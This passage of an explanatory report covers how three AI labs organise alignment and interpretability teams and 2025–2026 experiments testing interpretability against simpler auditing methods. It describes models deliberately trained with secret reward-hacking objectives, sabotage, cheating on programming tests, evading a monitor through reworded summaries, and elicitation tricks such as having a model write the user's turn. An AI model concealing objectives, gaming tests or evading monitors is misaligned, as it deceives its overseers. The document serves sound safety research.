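OpenAI's Superalignment team had combined interpretability, scalable oversight and generalisation research. After disbanding the team in May 2024, OpenAI spread this work over several groups. Anthropic kept interpretability and alignment in two separate teams, and Google DeepMind had subteams for both within a single group.

### Anthropic

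Leike joined Anthropic later that month. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there, with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. These areas made up most of Superalignment's programme apart from interpretability, which a team under Chris Olah was already studying at Anthropic.

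Firstpost's *Former OpenAI safety head Jan Leike joins rival firm Anthropic* repeats TechCrunch's account, based on an inside source, that Leike would report to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Neowin adds that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight staff would report to Leike. He probably took over a group that was already active, since Anthropic had been publishing on scalable oversight since 2022.

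By November 2025, Anthropic's *Research* page listed a separate mission for each team. The interpretability team's mission was to discover how language models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes". The alignment team's was to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. The interpretability team was therefore meant to study model internals whether or not the findings would be useful soon, while the alignment team could use any method that served its goal, including interpretability. Anthropic still listed the two teams separately in late 2026.

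Anthropic's alignment researchers also checked models before release. One of them, Sam Bowman, who was on leave from New York University, summarised the audit of Claude Opus 4 in a thread in May 2025. He wrote that the model was not as robustly aligned as his team would like, and that the team expected to need far stronger and more precise audit methods within a couple of years. The audit also found that Anthropic had accidentally contaminated the model's training data with the company's own alignment research.

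Evan Hubinger, who had written up Olah's views in 2019, led another group on this side. Its job was to look for ways Anthropic's own safety techniques and evaluations could fail. Hubinger (2024) introduced the group in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, citing a new requirement for internal review in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks.

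Anthropic's interpretability and alignment teams worked together most clearly on auditing. In March 2025 Anthropic credited both teams with a larger version of Olah's auditing game, in which several groups of researchers searched a model for an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into it. The interpretability team had 18 members in mid-2024, but Anthropic does not seem to have published a comparable figure for the alignment team.

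### Google DeepMind

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes one main team for technical work on existential risk from AI. The team had two parts, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment had subteams for mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and other topics. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and ran the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for responding to such capabilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor.

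The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the part of 2024 before the update, so it nearly doubled in under two years ($1.39 \times 1.37 \approx 1.9$). Its size depends on whom one includes. The team considered any figure between 30 and 50 people defensible, and calculated its growth using one of several possible definitions of who belonged to it. If it had 40 members in 2024, it would have started 2023 with about 21.

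These figures exclude Gemini Safety, a separate group that did safety training for the current Gemini models. Dragan led the wider organisation that contained both groups and a third, which worked on how to align models with people of differing values and viewpoints. DeepMind therefore kept its long-term research separate from daily product work, as Anthropic did with interpretability, but one person was responsible for both.

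The leaders named amplified oversight, frontier safety and mechanistic interpretability as their three "big bets" for the previous year and a half. They said interpretability might help the other work, a more modest role than Anthropic gave it in 2023.

Shah and colleagues reported disappointing results from their oversight work, in which they had tested debate with language models that weren't trained for it. When only the debaters could see the relevant information, debate helped the judge much less than seeing all the information would have, although theory suggested it should help about as much. Debate did not help a judge that had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, if at all, and debate has to improve with stronger debaters if it is to work on future systems. The researchers thought the arguments were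 good and attributed the results to the models' poor judging, so they planned to train the judges next.

In interpretability, the team had learned a good deal about how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, turns an answer it has already computed into the right letter on a multiple-choice test. The team had also tried to explain how models recall facts, but fell short of its goal. Its leaders had decided to stop work on the general science of how networks learn because they saw better uses for the time. Managers who oversee several lines of research can make such trades more easily than the head of a team dedicated to one.

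In early 2025 the interpretability subteam started a smaller group, Applied Interpretability, to get methods that use a model's internals into Gemini. Google DeepMind wrote in its job advertisement that the group would start with Arthur Conmy and one new hire, who would formally report to Neel Nanda, the head of interpretability. The new hire would spend about half their time on research and half on implementing known methods, including probes to help Frontier Safety detect people using a model for cyberattacks.

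The advertisement mentions one finished project, in which Conmy worked with Gemini Safety to build protections based on model internals into production models. Making activations available in the highly optimised software that runs Gemini for users had meant solving many awkward engineering problems. Later projects could reuse the solution with much less work.

By the end of 2025, DeepMind had divided its alignment work among more teams. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* page lists teams for automated alignment research and loss of control, alongside those for amplified oversight and interpretability. Some researchers worked on more than one of these subjects. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, for example, co-wrote DeepMind's reports on sparse autoencoders and a paper on whether models can evade monitors that read their chain of thought.

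### OpenAI

OpenAI published no comparable description of its teams, so the best overview is an outside survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which Arb Research compiled from public information. This third annual edition lists an Alignment team and a larger department called Safety Systems. Safety Systems had groups for interpretability, safety oversight, robustness, pretraining safety, safety research and trustworthy AI, and was about to add one for misalignment research. Preparedness, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and Model Policy were separate from both.

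Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda, only the personal views of Boaz Barak, a researcher there. The research had not necessarily stopped, since Leo Gao, who had led the work on GPT-4's features, was still listed among OpenAI's safety researchers. But the 2023 plan had named two leaders, a four-year deadline and a share of computing power, and outsiders could hold OpenAI to these commitments, whereas they had nothing similar for the groups of 2025.

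The survey also quotes Altman as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers choose for themselves. That may be true of topics, but Kahn's sources described managers refusing Superalignment's requests for computing power.

The groups' names don't reliably indicate their size or purpose. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team had only six or seven members besides him when OpenAI dissolved it and moved them elsewhere in the company.

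### What 80 papers show about priorities

Delaney, Guest and Williams tried to measure the labs' priorities from their published research. They reviewed existing research agendas and consulted experts to draw up a list of 11 areas of safety research. Then they went through the three companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title. A paper counted if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. The researchers read titles and abstracts, assigned each of the 80 papers to the area it fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

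Delaney and colleagues also considered whether research in each area improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation, or makes its products more useful.

| Area | Papers | Commercial incentive, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Strong for RLHF, which makes models more helpful; weak for debate |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Mostly indirect; helps with hiring and perhaps with future rules |
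| Robustness | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures and allows higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety and satisfies regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak; some remedies could make models less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable answers could open new markets |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak; a speculative search for alternatives to current methods |
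| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with reputation and privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Weak; findings could lead to regulation or liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed; useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Not among the areas they expected to stay neglected |

*Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. *Control* means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

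Half of the 80 papers were about human feedback or robustness, and another nine were about evaluations. In all of these areas, safety research also helps sell a model. Within human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that bring quick benefits, like RLHF, over debate and other speculative forms of scalable oversight. They predicted that work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would progress slowly without outside funding.

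Interpretability fits this explanation less well. Customers hardly notice it, its economic benefits are uncertain, and companies might fear that progress would encourage governments to demand explanations of what their models do. Yet interpretability was still the second-largest area. Because Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with incentives that all companies share.

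Their final count for the area is 19. They had corrected an earlier version that missed some papers, and the figure of 17 may be left over from it. If so, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63–74%. Since that is a clear majority either way, the 24% share for interpretability is weak evidence of OpenAI's or DeepMind's priorities.

The forecast about model organisms looks too pessimistic for Anthropic, which used one in its March 2025 auditing game. Control, which had no papers in the count, changed even faster, and by late 2025 Arb Research named all three labs among those working on it.

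The method also left gaps in the count. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the search missed it, partly because the title contained none of the search terms. The count for multi-agent safety at DeepMind is therefore zero, even though the company has an entire team for game theory and multi-agent research. The count ends in July 2024, about two months after OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, so it can't show what the new structures changed.

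Work on products is the largest omission from such a count. DeepMind rarely publishes what Gemini Safety does, mainly because much of that work is deploying known techniques, which doesn't yield research papers. Conmy's project with that group might never have appeared in the count, although it may have done more for the practical use of interpretability than several papers.

### Later estimates of staff

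*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting pretrained models by optimising their outputs. It attributes this work to post-training teams at most labs. It also estimates that the equivalent of at least 100 full-time staff work on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests.

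These numbers are very rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, says it specialises in almost none of the topics, and qualifies the figure of 500 with "in some sense". Many of those 500 people would probably describe their job as improving a product. The difference between that figure and the 30 to 50 people in DeepMind's AGI safety team mostly reflects different definitions of alignment. The estimates also cover the whole field, without a breakdown by lab.

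The incomplete lists of names in Arb Research's survey give some idea of who continued each line of research. For debate, the survey lists researchers from DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, but nobody from OpenAI, where the idea began. For reverse-engineering networks, it lists Olah, Gao and a larger number of people from universities and smaller organisations.

### Separate or joint teams

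The main argument for a separate interpretability team is that the research took years to produce anything a safety reviewer could use. Anthropic published its framework for analyzing transformers in 2021 and the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. During those years, a manager responsible for both interpretability and the next release would have had good reasons to move people to more urgent work.

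The DeepMind team saw a similar danger for itself. One member guessed that working only on safety practices for current products would slow the team's research about tenfold, because most of that work has little to do with misalignment. That member had an interest in keeping a research team, but the guess helps explain why DeepMind left most product work to Gemini Safety.

When OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders, its interpretability and oversight researchers lost their team at the same time. This shows the risk of combining the two groups, though OpenAI could have closed a separate interpretability team just as easily. A separate team is protected only while senior management wants it to exist, and Olah's position as a co-founder may have protected Anthropic's interpretability team as much as its being separate did.

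A further argument is that the people who use interpretability to check models trained with oversight methods should not have a stake in the training having worked. Anthropic's division between teams only partly achieved this independence. Its alignment team developed ways to train models and also audited the results, so the two teams were divided by research method, not by whether they trained or audited models. Hubinger's group was closer to an independent check because its task was to find fault with the company's safety work, but its members, like those of the other teams, still worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

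The case for a joint team is that researchers learn sooner what their colleagues need and whether a method works. Google DeepMind argued in its advertisement that interpretability will have no impact if nobody uses its techniques, and that real problems show which techniques help. The Applied Interpretability team was to try simple methods first and compare them with alternatives as basic as changing the model's instructions. If the alternatives worked better, the team was to move to a different problem and make the limitations of its methods known. This rule is easier to follow when the people who need the solution are in the same organisation and can say what they would otherwise use.

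However, DeepMind already had interpretability and oversight under the same leaders when it decided it needed a special group to bring methods into production, so sharing a team had evidently not been enough. It called the new group a pivot from the interpretability team's usual approach. At Anthropic, two separate teams ran an audit experiment together. Giving someone the specific job of turning a research method into a working tool, and the time to do it, may matter more than whether that person shares a manager with the tool's users. Three labs with different products, histories and leaders are too few to settle the question, and none of them has published a comparison of how long its methods took to reach a product.

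Moving closer to production also leaves people outside the lab with less evidence about interpretability in the very area where the lab has begun to rely on it. The advertisement warned applicants that some of the work would involve details of Gemini that they could not publish. It did not describe this as a serious drawback, and for a researcher who wants to make Gemini safer, it may not be one.

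## 2025: tests of interpretability against simpler methods

By early 2025 the labs could extract millions of features from a large model, but they had not shown that these features helped with a safety task more than simpler methods would. To test that, researchers need a task that would matter even if interpretability did not exist, a known right answer, and a serious attempt to do the task with simpler methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published such a test in March 2025, and only Anthropic's results looked encouraging for interpretability.

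### A search for a hidden objective

Anthropic's test was a large auditing game that its interpretability and alignment teams ran together. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the game. One group of researchers gave a language model a *reward-hacking* objective, meaning that it pursued whatever earns a high reward in training, even where its developers want something else. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. The researchers then trained the model to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench*, a later benchmark of auditing tools by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

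Interpretability's contribution to this success is less clear. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could point an auditor towards the objective, but so could semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. In an online discussion soon afterwards, Marks counted this search as a good baseline. He concluded that people could learn more from training data, without looking inside the model, than he had realised, and that fewer tasks needed interpretability.

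An auditor can search the training data only if the lab provides it, so the search is a poor baseline for outsiders. It is also especially powerful when the data describes the flaw, as was partly the case here. The researchers had trained the model on documents about the behaviour, a technique that Sheshadri and colleagues later adapted.

The game also produced a technique that needs neither the training data nor the activations. Chat models are trained on conversations in which markers show whose turn it is. If an auditor inserts the marker for the user's turn and lets the model continue, it writes what a user might say. A model that has learned not to reveal certain information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

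Each team could play only once, because people who know the objective can't search for it again, and some auditors are more skilled than others. The four results therefore show that people can find a concealed objective, but not which tool helped them find it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Text alone is therefore sometimes insufficient, although access to activations might not have been enough either.

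### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a narrower task with thousands of test cases, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model had a harmful purpose. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already do something that other methods can't.

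They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, one of DeepMind's open models. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. An SAE probe uses only a set $S$ of $k$ features from the dictionary:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b, \qquad s_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_{i \in S} v_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) + c, \qquad |S| = k$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, and training sets the weights and offsets. A high score $s$ means the probe classifies the request as harmful. The team chose the $k$ features either by taking those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless requests or by fitting a regression with a sparsity penalty.

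The team thought the SAE probe, which used a few meaningful features, should carry over better than a linear probe to new kinds of request, though they did not expect it to outperform one on requests similar to the training data. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can easily pick up accidental patterns in the data, such as a difference in punctuation.

The training set therefore had to differ from the final test. Some of its 4,046 requests contained jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to stop a model from refusing. Others looked harmful but weren't, because the user only asked how many words a harmful passage contained or told the model to ignore it. The final test used another 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set and new kinds of harmless request, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage in capitals.

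The linear probe was almost perfect on both sets. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. With around 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

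One possible explanation is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, so the linear probe combines many concepts that a short list of features leaves out. Another is that the model has the concept but the SAE failed to learn it. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and it did worse on the unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded some information relevant to the task, though that may not have been the only problem.

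*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later gave the second explanation some support. The researchers generated artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, but researchers have no list of a real model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary.

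The SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless requests included questions, whereas the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by using punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from this cleaning, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

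Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on many more datasets. SAE probes did better on some, mainly when many of the labels were wrong or there was little training data. But when the researchers added SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods and let a procedure pick or combine them, the results were not consistently better than with the ordinary methods alone. They also found that simple methods, such as looking at the ordinary texts to which a linear probe gave its highest scores, could uncover accidental patterns in the data.

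In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers described these results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They also warned that an SAE's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness, although much of the work on scaling SAEs had aimed to reduce that error. The study is only partly independent of DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a separate organisation that tests models for deception, also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

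The one exception was a study on detecting requests related to biological misuse. It found a slight advantage for SAEs, because a probe could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and so pick up clues scattered through it. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried this method, which sometimes beat a probe on a single token but did not consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

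### Detection or discovery

DeepMind's team cut back its basic research on SAEs in response to these and other results. Marks argued that the probing experiments had tested whether it helps a classifier to rely on only a few concepts, and that a negative answer would apply to any interpretability method. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier that used only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He also did not count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it finds. On that view, if probes win easily, the task did not require interpretability.

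Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he had changed his mind because several applications had failed and the SAEs themselves had faults. He would have accepted SAEs that performed almost as well as the linear probe, but he thought such a large gap suggested that they had missed the right concepts. He agreed that SAEs had succeeded mostly in discovery, where a researcher doesn't know what to look for. A probe can't help there, because training it requires examples of what it should find.

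One reader of the DeepMind post also objected that the researchers had started from a human definition of harmful intent, while a model may use a slightly different concept. A linear probe trained on human labels will find the best match for the human concept, whereas an SAE might find the model's. To test this, the reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

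Marks himself put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovering unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where people know what problem worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might tell users what it believes is true, or what it expects them to think is true. As long as users are right, both lead to the same answers, so labels based on those answers can't distinguish them. An auditor who could read the model's reasoning from its activations might still be able to tell which the model was doing. Another participant doubted this would matter much in practice, because researchers could put the same effort into collecting better data.

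Marks had some evidence for his view from an earlier experiment on a classifier that had learned to use a person's gender as a clue. Researchers identified the features related to gender and turned them off, without using any examples labelled by gender. But deleting the gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks acknowledged that the task had been easier than he had thought.

### Auditing agents

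If SAEs are mainly useful for discovery, the natural test is an audit in which the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. The March game had too few auditors to measure a tool's contribution. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human auditors with AI agents. Researchers can run an agent from the same starting state many times and compare its average success with and without a tool.

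Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the March game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts alone can account for this improvement, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time ($1 - 0.87^4$).

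Anthropic found that both interpretability and semantic search were key to winning the game. In one successful run, the agent formed the hypothesis about bottled water from interpretability evidence, then confirmed it by talking to the model. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, which makes them imperfect stand-ins for human auditors.

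Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A different agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and looked for anything worrying. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### A benchmark with 56 flawed models

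Sheshadri and colleagues, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, built 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B because a single model is a weak basis for comparing tools. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 documents describing it. They also used two kinds of training against confession. The milder kind trained the model on answers that kept the secret, and the stronger kind also penalised answers that revealed it. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, teaching method and training against confession ($14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$).

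The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct, which is a generous standard. Each combination of model and tool got 16 attempts.

| Added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Successful audits |
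|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of another agent's test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

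The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. The tools worked much better with this help, so their weakness without it came mostly from how the agent used them.

The benchmark included five white-box tools. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing. The others read its activations with an SAE, with a separate model trained to describe activations in words, or with the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder secrecy training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points on the document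 models and 3.8 on the conversation models. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Interpretability tools clearly helped in some cases, which the averages do not show. One model was sceptical of proposed AI regulation. In the document-trained version with the milder secrecy training, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features on AI governance helped the agent choose its questions. It succeeded 14 times with the tool that describes activations in words, but 15 times with each of two black-box tools with a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped to expose this behaviour, but when the agent had the model write the user's turn, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

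### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it. Some agents hardly used their tools. When agents had a tool that let them have the model continue raw text, they never used it in two-thirds of the runs. When agents could force the first words of the model's answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

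A tool can also distract an agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Summaries of test conversations, produced by Anthropic's auditing agent Petri, raised the number of times the investigating agent recognised a model that gave in to users' mistakes from 17 to 41 out of 64 attempts. But they lowered the number of times it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37 out of 64, because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions itself.

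Agents may not guess correctly even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed features for competitive programming and its problem format, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

This leaves some doubt about what the benchmark measured. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might have understood the hint, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders helped agents in a similar investigation. But a lab that wants to automate audits needs tools that its current agents can use, and the black-box tools did better by that standard. The researchers released the models and the agent, so people outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison, which they can't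 do with an audit of Claude.

Anthropic also tested its whole auditing procedure with a person leading the audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher and an auditing agent five models without saying which were dangerous. The pair identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. None of the three had learned to hide the sabotage, so catching them is only a minimum standard for such an audit.

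### Planted flaws and natural ones

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) wanted auditing to become a field in which researchers can measure whether their methods improve. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. A benchmark can also contain only the flaws that researchers thought of and knew how to plant.

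Planting a flaw may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations. An agent that compared the activations before and after such training could identify the subject much better than one that only asked the model questions. Here a white-box method beat a simpler one, but it depended on a trace that a naturally arising flaw may not leave. One black-box tool in the benchmark probably succeeded for a similar reason. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from raw text, but helped only modestly with the others.

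The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest type of model, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On that type, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the four types a naturally misaligned model would resemble. The probing method that Wen and colleagues tried on faulty code had already failed to carry over from planted flaws to natural ones.

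In 2026 Anthropic published a test from its fellowship programme that did not rely on planting behaviours in models. A system called CHIVE searches for unexpected behaviour in existing models, then tries to explain it by editing the prompt. If a model behaves differently after an edit, measured over 30 responses, the edited detail evidently affected its behaviour. The researchers then asked other agents to predict the results of such experiments. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is important evidence because the behaviours were natural, but all the questions were about the effects of changing a text, which probably favours agents that read the text closely. The test provides less evidence about models that conceal their reasons.

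### The missing examples of deception

Known answers are also hardest to get when a model is concealing something. A *deception detector* would warn overseers when a model is trying to mislead them, ideally based on its activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet show whether such a detector works, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They mean *strategic* deception, in which a system acts to create a false belief.

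Much apparent deception by models may be closer to a learned reflex than to a plan based on what someone else will believe. One experiment trained a model to judge loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of describing some people harshly. To find out, researchers have to change what the model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, testing each example separately.

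Role-play causes a different problem. Models rarely deceive when they speak as a helpful assistant, so researchers often put them in a story. In a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model guards a secret facility and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was safe and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. This looks like fiction writing, and writing a character who lies is not deception. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked Gemini who had probably written prompts of this kind, it often said an AI safety researcher.

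A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. It may have believed the prompt, so a researcher who labelled its statements as lies could be wrong. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters it played in MASK.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that any of the ways around these problems is sufficient. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. Models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive raise the same questions about belief and motive. Written reasoning is the best source of labels for current models, because some of them state outright that they intend to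 deceive. But if researchers label every other transcript as honest, a detector that responds only to words about deceiving will pass the test but miss a model that deceives without writing down its intention.

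## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over full reverse-engineering

In 2025, researchers had to decide what interpretability should aim for without being able to properly test a deception detector. Some wanted to keep working towards a complete account of how a model computes its answers, since anything less might miss what a deceptive model conceals. Others thought that nobody would produce one in time and that an incomplete account was already useful. Between April 2025 and December 2026, researchers from all three labs and from the interpretability company Goodfire publicly took sides.

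### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set the most ambitious target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's longer-term hope was a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing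 about how such systems worked. Anthropic's earlier target date therefore seems to reflect when he expected to need interpretability as much as how fast the research was moving. He did not specify which problems count or what share of them a tool has to detect, so people may well disagree about whether Anthropic has met the goal.

Amodei's best argument for interpretability was that it could provide direct evidence of deception. In 2025, people who worried about deception could point only to theory and somewhat artificial experiments, which many sceptics found unconvincing. If researchers could read a model's internal reasoning, they might catch it planning to deceive. Amodei also expected interpretability to help with jailbreaks. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but if they could see a model's internals, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He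 thought lenders could also use AI to assess mortgages, where the law requires an explanation for each decision.

Amodei based his optimism on the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, on circuit tracing, and on the auditing game of March 2025. He put the number of features found at over 30 million but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so by his own figures Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Excluding the features that never activated lowers that share. Anthropic had also traced only a few circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

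He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He also supported export controls on chips, partly because a lead of one or two years over China would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

### Interpretability as one layer among several

The following month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He still considered interpretability worth the investment, but as one layer in a set of imperfect safeguards. Introducing a later interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In an extract included in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says models are too messy and complex to understand well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.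 He thought the field had already produced useful safety tools and could produce more if it accepted this limit.

A guarantee is hard to give because it covers everything a model might do. Researchers can show that a model is deceptive with one well-supported case, but to rule out deception they have to know that nothing important is happening in the parts they cannot explain, such as features missing from a dictionary or the error terms in an attribution graph.

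An imperfect tool can still help a great deal if it catches what other tools miss. Suppose that reading a model's transcripts misses 20% of its deceptive acts and a probe misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of the acts escape both. But if the probe misses every act that reading the transcripts misses, 20% still escape and the probe adds nothing, even though its own accuracy is the same in both cases. Google DeepMind values methods that use a model's internals because they are "decorrelated" from other safety tools, meaning that they tend to fail in different situations. Researchers lack the labelled examples needed to measure this for deception.

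Amodei's goal of catching "most" problems doesn't require a guarantee either, and he too wanted to use interpretability alongside other methods. The two men disagreed mainly about whether interpretability could catch problems "reliably", and whether that would require understanding nearly all of a model.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

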